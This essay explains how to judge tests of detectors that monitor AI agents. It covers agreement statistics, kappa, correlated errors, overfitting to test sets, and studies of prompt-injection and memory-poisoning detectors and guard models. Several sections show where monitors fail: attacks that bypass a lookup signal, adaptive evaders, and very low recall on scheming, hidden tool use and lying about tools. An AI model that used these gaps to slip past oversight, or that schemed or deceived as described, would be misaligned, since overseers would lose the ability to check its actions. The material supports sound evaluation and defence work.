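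Errors can't cancel in this way in the running example, because an F1 of 1.00 means there are none. Once a larger test produces a few mistakes, they can cancel, and the team then has to compare verdicts scenario by scenario.

### High agreement among failures

*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that agreement can mislead when nearly every attempt fails. The researchers took 12 saved points at which an AI agent had failed a computing task. From each point, three models from the GPT-5.6 family each tried three ways to recover: retrying, checking the work, or handing over to a new agent. Each model tried each method eight times per point, for 864 attempts in total.

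Their agreement figure concerns which recovery method did best, not yes-or-no verdicts. They took one attempt at each method from the first four repeats and listed the best method, or methods if several tied. They did the same with the last four repeats and checked whether the two lists matched. They measured success by how often the methods on the first list worked in the last four repeats.

| Model | Lists that matched | Success of the listed methods |
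|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.6% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.4% | 8.3% |

For Luna, the two lists matched only when all three methods failed both times, which made each list a three-way tie. Twelve starting points are enough to show that high agreement can occur with almost no success, but too few to rank the models reliably, since the 95% interval for Sol's success rate runs from 0 to 19.6%.

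In 487 of the 864 attempts, the model didn't follow the required procedure, and all but one of these scored zero because the solution couldn't be counted. A detector test can go wrong in the same way if the software records every unreadable reply as "no". The verdicts will then match on every run, and those on the negative scenarios will also be correct.

Xu and colleagues also prove that a record of which method won can't reveal how often the methods succeed. Take two methods that succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. Compare them with two that succeed with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. The proof has three steps:

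1. Write each result as 1 for success or 0 for failure, and call the results of the first pair of methods Y₁ and Y₂.
2. Define new results Z₁ = 1 − Y₂ and Z₂ = 1 − Y₁. These succeed with probabilities 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, exactly like the weaker pair.
3. Subtracting gives Z₁ − Z₂ = Y₁ − Y₂ in every round. The running totals therefore differ by the same amount, and the same method leads or ties throughout.

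Any given pattern of winners and ties is equally likely from either pair of methods, however many rounds the researchers run. The average success rate of the two methods in each pair is enough to tell the pairs apart.

A similar argument applies to a detector's repeated verdicts. If we reverse every verdict, any two runs that matched before still match, so a detector and its exact opposite have identical disagreement rates. The team can distinguish them with labelled scenarios but not with extra runs.

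Agreement can also fall without quality falling. In a separate planning test with GPT-5.6 Terra, Xu and colleagues increased the attempts at each method from one to four. Agreement fell from 40.4% to 8.3% because ties became rarer, but the success rate stayed at about 76%.

### Cohen's kappa

When two detectors judge the same cases, some of their agreement may be chance. Two detectors that each raise an alarm on a random 5% of cases will agree about 90% of the time, mostly because both usually say "no". Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

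κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement rate we would expect if each detector kept its own alarm rate but flagged cases at random. Suppose two detectors judge 100 cases and each flags five, with only one case flagged by both. They agree on 92 cases. Chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95², or 0.905, so their 92% agreement is only slightly better than chance, and κ is 0.015/0.095, or 0.16.

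If both detectors label every case "no", or both label every case "yes", observed agreement and chance agreement are both 1, and κ is 0/0. Such data contain no evidence that the detectors can distinguish one case from another. If one detector labels every case "no" and the other flags a single case in 100, they agree 99% of the time but κ is zero.

Suppose the team in the running example tests another detector that also gets all eight scenarios right. Both output "yes" four times and "no" four times, so chance agreement is 0.5 and κ is 1. But κ is also 1 for detectors X and Y, which gave identical answers to four scenarios and were both wrong on two of them. Kappa corrects for chance matches but doesn't compare the detectors' answers with the correct ones.

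A κ of 1 on eight scenarios is also weak evidence that the two detectors will agree on new ones. If the eight are random draws, the 95% upper bound on how often the detectors disagree is 31%, the same as the bound on the error rate after eight correct answers out of eight.

### Detectors that make the same mistakes

Agreement between two detectors is good evidence of accuracy only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of cases, and let r be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.09r, and the chance that they disagree is 0.18(1 − r).

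| Correlation between errors (r) | How often they agree | Chance that an agreed verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

The detectors are equally accurate in every row. As their errors become more correlated, they agree more often, but the verdicts they agree on are less likely to be correct. When their errors are perfectly correlated, the second detector adds no information.

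Two detectors can make the same errors because they use the same language model, or because their different models learned from similar data. Yang and colleagues' results offer some indirect evidence. On a dataset of 95 malicious skills from public sites, switching from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4 lowered recall from 92% to 39% for skill-scanner, from 87% to 66% for skill-vetter and from 73% to 47% for AI-Infra-Guard. These detectors work in different ways, so the shared drop suggests that GPT-5.4 is weak at detecting this kind of skill. Recall alone doesn't show how many of the same skills the detectors missed.

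A fourth detector, NVIDIA's skillspector, caught 99% of the same malicious skills with GPT-5.4 and 96% with only its fixed rules and no language model. A team that wants independent confirmation would learn more from combining different methods than from giving one model two different prompts.

### Two gates built on the same code

Shared code can produce perfect agreement on a very large test. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) compares OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, with two security-focused versions of it. Metere develops both, and the commercial version includes everything in the open one. Each has a content gate, which decides whether to block a message.

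Metere generated 80,000 test samples, half of them attacks, from templates. Both content gates had precision and recall of 1.00 and gave identical verdicts on every sample. But the attack templates contained the patterns that the gates are built to match, so the test mainly confirmed that the gates detect those patterns. Metere acknowledges this and treats it as a test of coverage, not of performance on new attacks.

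The open version and the full commercial version agreed perfectly on the parts they shared, but only the commercial version has a monitor for unusual behaviour. With the monitor on, the two disagreed widely, because the commercial version blocked about 94% of the harmless samples. The test was sending roughly 250 samples a second, which the monitor treated as suspicious.

Metere reports a McNemar statistic of zero for the two content gates. McNemar's test compares b, the number of cases that only one gate blocks, with c, the number that only the other gate blocks:

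(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

When two detectors never disagree, the formula for the test statistic divides by zero, so the reported zero is a convention. The test checks whether disagreements lean in one direction, which helps show whether one detector raises more alarms than the other. Even a calculated value near zero wouldn't show that the detectors agree. If each blocked 5,000 cases that the other allowed, the statistic would be 1/10,000 despite 10,000 disagreements.

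Metere also had language models write new attacks, and recall was again 1.00 for both gates. After Metere widened the patterns for passwords and other secrets, the open version's gate blocked 14.6% more of the messages from four models. Some of the increase may be chance, because the models wrote new messages for the second test. But recall stayed at 1.00. A message counted as an attack only if a gate blocked it or it matched a separate list of patterns, so the recall calculation left out attacks that fitted neither. Comparing the two gates would not have revealed the gap in the patterns, because both gates used the same ones.

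### When zero disagreement is informative

Zero disagreement between runs is evidence of a stable detector only if the runs could have differed. The team should turn off caching, use a new seed for each run, keep the temperature it will use in practice, and compare individual verdicts before combining them by vote. It can check the set-up by adding a borderline scenario that is known to get different verdicts from the detector. If all 50 verdicts match on that scenario too, something in the test is probably suppressing the variation.

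If the runs could have produced different verdicts, 50 identical verdicts show that the detector is fairly consistent on that scenario. Comparing that verdict with the correct label then shows whether the detector is right.

Agreement between two detectors is more persuasive if they rely on different models and methods, if the test includes both positive and negative scenarios, and if nobody based the scenarios on the patterns the detectors look for. Even then, the team needs some labelled cases to find out how often both are wrong.

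Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement, because when two verdicts on the same case differ, one of them must be wrong. Even without labels, if two detectors disagree on 20% of cases, the team knows that their error rates add up to at least 20% and that at least one detector is wrong on 10% or more. In live use, the team can have a person check the disagreements, along with a random sample of the cases where the detectors agree, since shared mistakes appear only there.

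## Why may a result on fixed scenarios fail on new inputs?

The 31% bound assumes that the scenarios were drawn at random from the situations live agents will encounter, but the team wrote all eight by hand. The bound accounts only for random sampling error, not for systematic differences between the scenarios and live use. To judge how large those differences are, the team needs information about live use that the test results don't contain.

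### A detector that looks for one word

Suppose the agent deletes a file it should have kept in each of the four positive scenarios and deletes nothing in the four negative ones. A detector that raises an alarm whenever the word "delete" appears in the transcript gets all eight right. Because its rule is fixed, it also gets all 400 verdicts right, and would continue to do so however many times the same scenarios were repeated.

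Live agents break their instructions in other ways, such as emailing a confidential document, and some delete files because the user asked. If deletions occur in 30% of violations and 10% of innocent sessions, the detector's recall is 30% and its false-positive rate is 10%. If half of live sessions contain a violation, its error rate is then 40%, above the 31% bound.

The perfect score came from how the team wrote its scenarios, not from luck. The detector was certain to get all eight of them right. If the team had instead drawn four violations and four innocent sessions at random from live use, the probability of getting all eight right would have been 0.3⁴ × 0.9⁴, or 0.5%, because the detector catches 30% of violations and correctly clears 90% of innocent sessions. Writing more scenarios the same way wouldn't help. With 59 scenarios and no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would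 fall to 5%, but the actual error rate would still be 40%.

The live error rate is a weighted average:

w × (error rate on the kinds of situation tested) + (1 − w) × (error rate on all other kinds)

Here w is the share of live situations that are of the tested kinds. In this example, the tested kinds are violations with a deletion and innocent sessions without one, and w is 60%. The detector is always right on these sessions and always wrong on the other 40%. The eight scenarios provide evidence only about the error rate on the tested kinds, not about the error rate on other kinds or about w.

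One more scenario, such as one where the agent deletes a file at the user's request, could have exposed the rule. But the team would have had to suspect the word "delete" to think of writing it.

### Giveaways in published test sets

Researchers have found detectors relying on giveaways like this in much larger tests. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that use the log of an agent's actions to classify whether an attacker has taken control of the agent through instructions planted in something it read. They used two public benchmarks: AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 sessions generated by a language model, and AgentDojo, from which they took recorded runs of five models.

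They measured most results by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A simple detector that weighs words and word pairs reached 0.999 on AgentDrift. The term that counted most strongly towards "not an attack" was "2026", which appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions and 5% of the attacked ones. The generator had used a different template for each category of session. Removing all digits barely changed the score, because many other template words also differed between harmless and attacked sessions.

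On AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the sessions where the attack succeeded, 94.7% of the sessions where it failed, and none of the harmless sessions. A detector that matches those phrases finds planted text, whether or not the agent acted on it.

Even a holdout set can contain the same cues that give away the label in the training data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and trained classifiers on a language model's internal activity as it read them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.997 on held-out prompts from datasets that had also supplied training data. When Fomin tested on each dataset in turn after training only on the others, the AUC was 0.912. Across four models, leaving out whole datasets gave results 8.0 to 16.5 points lower than ordinary cross-validation.

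Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset was often enough to get the label right. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Dataset recognition doesn't fully explain the gap, which remained at 12.5 points of accuracy on five datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt.

### Splitting by run, by scenario or by family

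Near-duplicates cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the team has 400 fresh transcripts, 50 for each scenario, and randomly assigns 320 to building the detector and 80 to testing it. Each scenario will have about 40 transcripts for building and 10 for testing. A program could label each test transcript by copying the label of the most similar building transcript, which would nearly always be another run of the same scenario. It could score close to 100% without using any information about what counts as a violation.

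The team should therefore put all runs of a scenario on the same side of the split. If two scenarios have the same story but different file names, they belong to one family, and the whole family must also stay on one side.

A classifier can score lower on sessions from settings that were absent from its training data. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, measured this drop for memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants a false instruction in an agent's stored memory and the agent follows it later. Leong trained classifiers to tell successful attacks from failed ones in 2,520 sessions, 40 for each combination of nine models and seven defences. The AUC was 0.990 when Leong split the sessions at random between training and test sets, and 0.907 when all sessions from a combination had to be in the same set.

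The classifiers' input for each session was 19 numbers describing which tools the agent called and in what order. There were only 22 distinct patterns of these numbers across all 2,520 sessions, so almost every test session had an exact match in the training data. A lookup table of the patterns did as well as the trained classifier. When Leong tested on patterns that weren't in the table, accuracy fell to the level of always guessing the more common answer.

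Even 0.907 is probably too high for new situations. Leong points out that both sides of the grouped split shared scenario templates, prompts and task structures, and that nobody ran the stronger test of holding out whole templates.

### New cases, new types and deliberate evasion

Inputs can be new in different ways, and a small test supports a different claim about each.

A new case of a known type might be a different agent deleting a file it should have kept. A small test provides some evidence about such cases if its scenarios are varied examples of the type, but the team has to count scenarios separately for each type. Suppose none of the four positive scenarios was missed. If all four show wrongful deletions, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate for deletions is 53%, still assuming random draws within that type. If each shows a different type of violation, the bound for each type is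 95%, because it is based on only one scenario.

For new types of violation, the relevant sample size is the number of types tested, however many scenarios each type has. If the types were random draws and the detector either caught or missed each type completely, catching four out of four would give the same 53% upper bound on the share of types missed. But the team wrote down the types it could think of rather than drawing them at random, so the test supports hardly any claim about other types.

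A result on fixed scenarios may also fail to hold when someone deliberately chooses inputs that the detector gets wrong. If a detector misses 1% of ordinary violations, a random sample of 100 would contain about one miss, but a person who learns which violations it misses can use one every time. An error rate averaged over scenarios that nobody designed to avoid detection therefore gives no useful bound on that person's success. The team would need a test in which skilled people try to defeat the detector, and the result would apply only to the methods and effort they used. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven detector evaluations, and one included attackers who adapted to the detector.

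A clean result from a test like that can also be uninformative. Leong tried disguised versions of the memory attack, but none of the 1,016 attempts made the agent do what the attacker wanted. The detector had no successful attack to catch or miss, so Leong doesn't treat the result as evidence about evasion.

### Intrusion detectors and unseen attack families

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) separates known attack types from new ones especially clearly. It tests network intrusion detectors, programs that use summaries of network connections to decide which belong to an attack. Zaro trained four detectors, two built from decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost) and two neural networks (a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer). The data covered six families of attack. Each detector's alarm threshold allowed false alarms on about 1% of harmless connections, and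 every experiment ran five times with different random samples.

When the training and test data contained the same six families, the detectors caught between 99.9% and 100% of attacks. Zaro then removed each family in turn from the training data, retrained the detectors and tested them on the missing family.

| Family missing from training | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
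| Flooding a server from many machines (DDoS) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Other denial-of-service attacks (DoS) | 99% | 98% | 4% | 4% |
| Port scanning | 48% | 10% | 6% | 7% |
| Password guessing | 57% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Average of all six families | 76% | 40% | 26% | 23% |

The other two families had too few test records for reliable separate figures. All four detectors still caught DDoS attacks without having trained on them, probably because these resemble the DoS attacks that remained in the training data.

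Near-duplicates account for little of the drop. Zaro had already removed about 385,000 exact copies, 18% of the records, but the random split could still put connections from one attack session in both the training and test sets. When Zaro retested three detectors, training them on earlier traffic and testing them on later traffic, detection of known families fell only slightly, to between 96.2% and 99.8%.

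Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, and added the missing-family test only to check that the substitute worked. It did not, because the detectors still caught 91% to 99.7% of known attacks under the strongest moderate alterations but missed most of the new ones. Testing only on altered attacks would have made the detectors look ready for new attacks.

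The results for missing families also varied with the training sample. The random forest caught 81% to 85% of port scans in two of the five repeats and 23% to 26% in the other three. On a second dataset the averages were higher for the tree-based detectors (83% and 71%) and similar for the 1D-CNN (29%), so the size of the drop depends on the data as well as the detector.

### Guard models and unfamiliar failures

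These intrusion detectors are small classifiers working on 82 numbers, and a language model that reads whole conversations might generalise better. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, using guard models, which are language models that flag unsafe conversations. Commercial guard models are trained on huge safety datasets, so it is hard to find a type of failure that was missing from their training data. The researchers therefore trained their own on 85,164 labelled conversations that left out seven types of failure. They had a language model check samples of the training data for each missing type. It usually reported matches in under 1% of the sample, and most of those were false positives.

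With false alarms limited to 1% of familiar safe conversations, a guard model with 9 billion parameters caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. Its recall on the seven unfamiliar types was very uneven:

| Type of failure missing from training | Recall |
|---|---|
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 46.3% |
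| Scheming | 37.1% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% |

The average of the seven is 31%. Feng and colleagues give 38.8%, but that average also includes the familiar unsafe conversations.

Adding more types to the training data didn't reliably solve the problem. Guard models trained on six of the seven types got noticeably better at recognising the type left out when it was hidden tool use or scheming. For most types, they did little better than a set of models that had each learned one extra type.

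The researchers also combined the guard model with measures of how unusual a conversation was compared with the training data. This raised the average for the seven types from 31% to 39%. But the combined monitor flagged 97.8% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none. A simpler combination had a similar problem, and adding 20 Swahili examples to its reference data cut these false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6%. So developers can reduce false alarms on unusual but harmless inputs once they know about them.

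### New tools and new benchmarks

Some changes between a test and live use don't make results worse. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on sessions with new user names, companies and dates, then on sessions with new tasks. Neither change produced a measurable drop in performance.

Unfamiliar tools changed which detector performed best. The researchers hid a growing share of tool names at test time, so that the detectors treated those tools as unknown. A small neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls was the best of three detectors when it knew every tool, with an AUC of 0.936, but the worst when all names were hidden, at 0.674. The simplest detector, which ignores tool names and uses features such as session length, stayed at 0.830. The ranking changed at the point where the names of about half the tool calls were still known.

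The problem arose because the neural network represents every unfamiliar tool with one special input, which never occurred in training. The researchers partly fixed it by replacing a fifth of the tool names with that input during training. This raised the AUC with all names hidden from 0.674 to 0.794 without reducing performance when the tools were known. A team could miss the problem if its test scenarios used only tools from its training data.

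The largest drop came from changing the benchmark. Detectors trained on AgentDrift had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo, no better than guessing. The same designs scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the difficulty of AgentDojo alone doesn't explain the drop. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, their attacks and their definition of a successful attack, and the study can't show which difference mattered most.

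These results suggest a practical rule for splitting data, which is to hold out whatever will be new in live use. The cost varies widely:

| What the researchers held out | Detector | AUC when familiar | AUC when held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks (Abbasi and colleagues) | Neural network reading tool calls | 0.936 | 0.916, within chance variation |
| Combinations of model and defence (Leong) | Random forest | 0.990 | 0.907 |
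| Source dataset (Fomin) | Classifier on internal activity | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| All tool names (Abbasi and colleagues) | Neural network reading tool calls | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| Benchmark (Abbasi and colleagues) | Word and word-pair weights | 0.996 | 0.520 |

The rows come from different detectors and data, so they don't give a general ranking of the kinds of change. For example, Abbasi and colleagues note that in a study called MCPShield, the scores of detectors using details of each tool call fell from 0.898 to 0.640 on new tasks.

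### Detectors that do transfer

Some detectors keep working on unfamiliar inputs. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released. It gives a language model the original request and a record of the agent's actions, and the model judges whether the latest step serves an aim that didn't come from the user. The researchers didn't train it on either benchmark, and on AgentDojo it reached an AUC of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

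AlignmentCheck compares what the agent did with what the user asked for, and a mismatch between the two is close to the definition of a hijacked agent. It doesn't read the tools' output, where attackers plant their text, so it can't rely on fixed phrases there. The researchers think this approach may explain its success but say their design can't prove it. Meta had also evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the result may somewhat overstate how well AlignmentCheck performs.

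Skipping the training isn't enough by itself. Feng and colleagues gave a written set of principles to a 9-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions but not specially trained for safety. Its recall averaged only 14% on the seven unfamiliar types, compared with 31% for the trained guard model. It sometimes gave safe conversations very bad scores, so the researchers had to set a strict threshold. AlignmentCheck may have done better partly because it uses much larger models.

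Leong found a different reason for transfer. The classifier relied mainly on whether the agent looked something up in memory before sending an email. In this attack, the agent normally had to look up the attacker's address before it could send anything there. When Leong left one model out of training at a time, the AUC was 1.000 for six of the nine models and 0.750, 0.083 and 0.000 for the other three. The model with an AUC of 0.000 sent the email without the usual lookup.

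That signal disappears if the attack takes another route. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the classifier flagged all 39 successful attacks in which the agent looked up the memory itself. It flagged none of the 57 in which the surrounding software inserted the memory into the prompt, because the log then contained no lookup. Between 25% and 58% of harmless sessions, depending on the set-up, also included a lookup before an email. So a signal that transfers well across models because the attack requires it can still be a poor sign of wrongdoing.

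A detector that does well on one kind of new input may not do well on another. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested four detectors on sessions where both the agent's language model and its surrounding software were new. A detector using Qwen3-80B had the highest AUC, 0.998, and one using TabPFN, a model for tabular data, had the lowest, 0.662. On another test of unfamiliar inputs, the Qwen detector had the lowest AUC, 0.810, and the TabPFN detector had the second highest, 0.874.

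If the team's detector is a prompted language model that compares the agent's actions with its instructions, AlignmentCheck's results probably indicate how it will perform on new inputs better than the intrusion detectors' results do. AlignmentCheck's AUC held up on a new benchmark, but its false-alarm rate was much less stable. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift, where some of the harmless sessions were deliberately difficult. If attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, about a third of its alarms would be correct at the AgentDojo rate and about one in 19 at the AgentDrift rate.

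## How do small test sets make a detector look better and steadier than it is?

Eight scenarios can easily include none of the inputs on which the detector gives inconsistent answers, even if a team draws them at random from live use. If the team also uses those scenarios to choose between versions of the detector, the chosen version's score will usually be too high.

### Missing every unstable input

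Suppose a detector always gives the same verdict on 85% of live inputs. On each of the other 15%, the unstable inputs, it raises an alarm in 60% of runs. Two runs on an unstable input differ 48% of the time, so the average disagreement across all live inputs is 0.15 × 48%, or 7.2%.

If 15% of inputs are unstable and the team draws eight at random, the chance that none of the eight is unstable is 0.85^8, or 27%. In that case, the team finds zero disagreement, and precision, recall and F1 don't vary across runs. Running each scenario 5,000 times instead of 50 would give the same result.

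More runs help only if the test set includes an unstable scenario whose verdict rarely changes. If each unstable scenario got its less common verdict in only 2% of runs, 50 runs of one such scenario would miss that verdict 36% of the time, and the chance of finding zero disagreement across the whole test would be 45%.

A language model judge can be unstable and still show zero disagreement on a small test set. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared ten models' answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with a fixed set of reference answers, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature zero. Its flip rate was 4.9% overall and about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed, so its verdict changed on roughly one comparison in eight. A random sample of eight comparisons would miss all of these about a third of the time and show zero disagreement.

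Claude Haiku 4.5 was much steadier, flipping only 0.13% of its verdicts on the same benchmark. Eight random comparisons would nearly always show no flips, correctly suggesting that it is steady. But seeing no flips is only about three times as likely with Haiku as with Gemini, so it is weak evidence that a judge is as steady as Haiku.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports an even higher rate of change. When the researchers reran an Arena-Hard judge without changing anything, 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts changed, while the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. At that rate, one rerun of eight random prompts would show no change about 15% of the time. The researchers warn that the rate could be different for a judge that classifies single responses, as a detector does.

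### Choosing clear-cut scenarios

A team needs a correct answer for every scenario, so it tends to choose scenarios whose answers nobody would dispute. The detector is probably more stable on these too. Suppose half of live inputs are clear-cut and half are borderline, and that 2% of the clear-cut inputs and 28% of the borderline ones are unstable, so the overall share is still 15%. A test set of eight clear-cut scenarios would contain no unstable ones 85% of the time, compared with 7% for eight borderline scenarios.

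*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a stability check of Jev, a model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a grading criterion. With one wording of the question, 2.9% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once in five passes over a set of chemistry answers. All of these were borderline cases, with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Without such cases, the check would have found no changes.

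The subjects a test set covers can also affect how steady a judge looks. In Yagubyan's test of two judges, each had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29 questions, mostly in coding, writing and reasoning. Eight questions picked at random would include at least one of a judge's unstable questions 95% of the time, but a set of questions on other subjects would miss most of them.

### The best of 20 versions

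While building a detector, a team might try 20 versions of its prompt. If each version is right on 80% of scenarios, it has a 0.8^8, or 17%, chance of getting all eight right. If the versions' results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is

1 − (1 − 0.168)^20 = 97.5%

On average, three or four of the 20 will have perfect scores. If the team picks one of them and tests it on eight new scenarios, its expected score is 80%, or 6.4 out of eight, and its chance of another perfect score is 17%. The score is likely to drop even though the detector hasn't got worse, because the team chose it for a score that was partly luck. Statisticians call this drop regression to the mean, and they call the inflation of the chosen version's original score the winner's curse.

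Choosing a version by its test score still helps if some versions really are better. If ten versions are right 70% of the time and ten are right 90% of the time, a version picked from those with perfect scores will be right about 88% of the time on average. That is better than the 80% average for all 20, but well below the 100% the team measured.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for how much the best candidate's measured result overstates its true one:

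overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured results, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. κ is the expected maximum of one standard normal draw per candidate, about 1.87 for 20 candidates. The formula assumes that results follow a bell curve. If all 20 versions are really right 80% of the time, h² is zero and the best score averages about 82% on 2,000 scenarios and 85% on 200. The bell curve is a poor approximation for eight scenarios, where an exact calculation gives an average best score of 99.7%.

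Selection also invalidates the 31% bound on the error rate. If all 20 versions had an error rate of 40%, there would still be a 29% chance that at least one got eight out of eight, in which case the team would wrongly report a bound of 31%. To allow for 20 attempts, the team can divide the 5% by 20, which raises the bound to 1 − 0.0025^(1/8), or 53%. This correction works even if the versions' results are related, but the team must choose all 20 versions before seeing any results.

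### Versions that make the same mistakes

The 97.5% figure holds only if the versions' results are independent, but versions tested on the same eight scenarios are likely to fail on the same ones. Suppose 10% of live scenarios are so hard that every version fails on them, and each version has an independent 8/9 chance of getting any other scenario right. Each version is still right 80% of the time overall. But a version can get a perfect score only if none of the eight scenarios is hard, which has a probability of 0.9^8, or 43%. In that case, about eight of the 20 versions will get perfect scores. The chance of at least one perfect score therefore falls from 97.5% to 43%, and it would fall to 17% if all 20 versions made exactly the same mistakes.

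When versions share mistakes, it is less likely that any of them will get a perfect score by luck, but a lucky perfect score is still no more trustworthy. In each of these cases, the chosen version will still be right on only 80% of new scenarios.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how much choosing the best of several versions matters on public leaderboards. Their main example uses 27 versions because Meta privately tested that many versions of Llama 4 before one release and published the best. In their calculations of how large a lead has to be, 27 related versions are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the related versions' scores are.

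### Tuning a threshold or prompt on the test set

Choosing an alarm threshold also means choosing between versions of the detector. Suppose a detector's scores for violations and innocent cases follow overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the best possible threshold classifies 80% of cases correctly. If the team fixes that threshold before the test, it has a 17% chance of a perfect result on four violations and four innocent cases. If it sets the threshold after seeing the scores, it can get a perfect result whenever all four violations score higher than all four innocent cases, which happens 36% of the time. Whatever threshold it picks will be right on at most 80% of new cases.

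*SALLIE* (2026), a detector of malicious prompts, avoided this by choosing its thresholds on validation data and keeping them fixed for the held-out test.

Measured gains from prompt edits can mislead in a similar way, even when a team tries the edits one at a time. If an edit lowers accuracy by 5 points and the test's random error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the edit will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and a team that keeps every apparent improvement will then keep it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* shows that in those cases the measurement is too high by about 1.53 standard deviations on average, so the harmful edit will seem to have raised accuracy by an average of about 2.6 points.

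### Looking at a holdout set more than once

Each time a team checks its score on a holdout set and changes the detector in response, some information about those scenarios gets into the detector. Suppose the team sees only the total score, and a program that answers "yes" to all eight scenarios gets four right. If the team changes the answer on scenario 1 to "no", the score rises if "no" is correct and falls if it isn't. After eight looks in total, the team can work out every answer and could write a program that gets a perfect score by listing them. Few teams would do this on purpose, but repeatedly editing a prompt and checking the score can also fit a detector to the test scenarios.

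Overfitting can happen with a large holdout set too, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated with random data. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 features each and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could really do better than 50%. They used half the examples for training and half as a holdout set, and built a classifier in three steps:

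1. Measure how strongly each feature correlates with the label in both halves.
2. Keep features whose correlations are large enough and have the same sign in both halves, then take the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training half.
3. Let those features vote on each example.

The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set and about 50% on fresh data. The holdout score was too high because the features had been chosen partly by using the holdout set.

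Dwork and colleagues also proposed Thresholdout, a method for reusing a holdout set safely. The analyst submits a classifier, and if its training and holdout scores are within a set tolerance of each other, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the method returns the holdout score with random noise added. This reveals so little about the holdout set that the analyst can check many classifiers without overfitting to it.

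Thresholdout can't help with a test set of only eight scenarios. The smallest workable tolerance is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, and the experiment used 0.04 with 10,000 examples. Eight scenarios would therefore need a tolerance of about 1.4, but two accuracies can't differ by more than 1.

### Replaced scenarios and unpublished failures

A team can also change the scenarios instead of the detector. When the detector fails on a scenario, the team may decide the scenario was ambiguous and write a new one. If the team keeps doing this until the detector passes eight, the final score is perfect whatever the real error rate. A detector that is right 80% of the time needs ten scenarios on average to pass eight, so the team would discard only about two.

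Some failed scenarios are badly written or mislabeled. But the scenarios that the detector passed may have the same problems, and a team that reviews only failures won't find them. A reviewer who doesn't know the verdicts can check all the scenarios by the same standard.

Unpublished results can also make detectors look better than they are. If 20 teams each test a different detector that is right 80% of the time, on average three or four of them will get a perfect score on eight random scenarios. If only those teams publish, readers will see the perfect scores and none of the lower ones.

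A single company can also inflate its score by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies could do this privately on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by people's votes on pairs of answers. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the expected best score by about 50 points, equivalent on the Arena's rating scale to winning 57% of votes against an equal opponent instead of 50%.

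### Inflated accuracy in brain-scan research

*Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people, most of them using brain scans. The median study had 80 participants. Studies with larger samples tended to report lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size. More data should normally help a classifier, so this pattern suggests that many of the small studies overestimated their accuracy.

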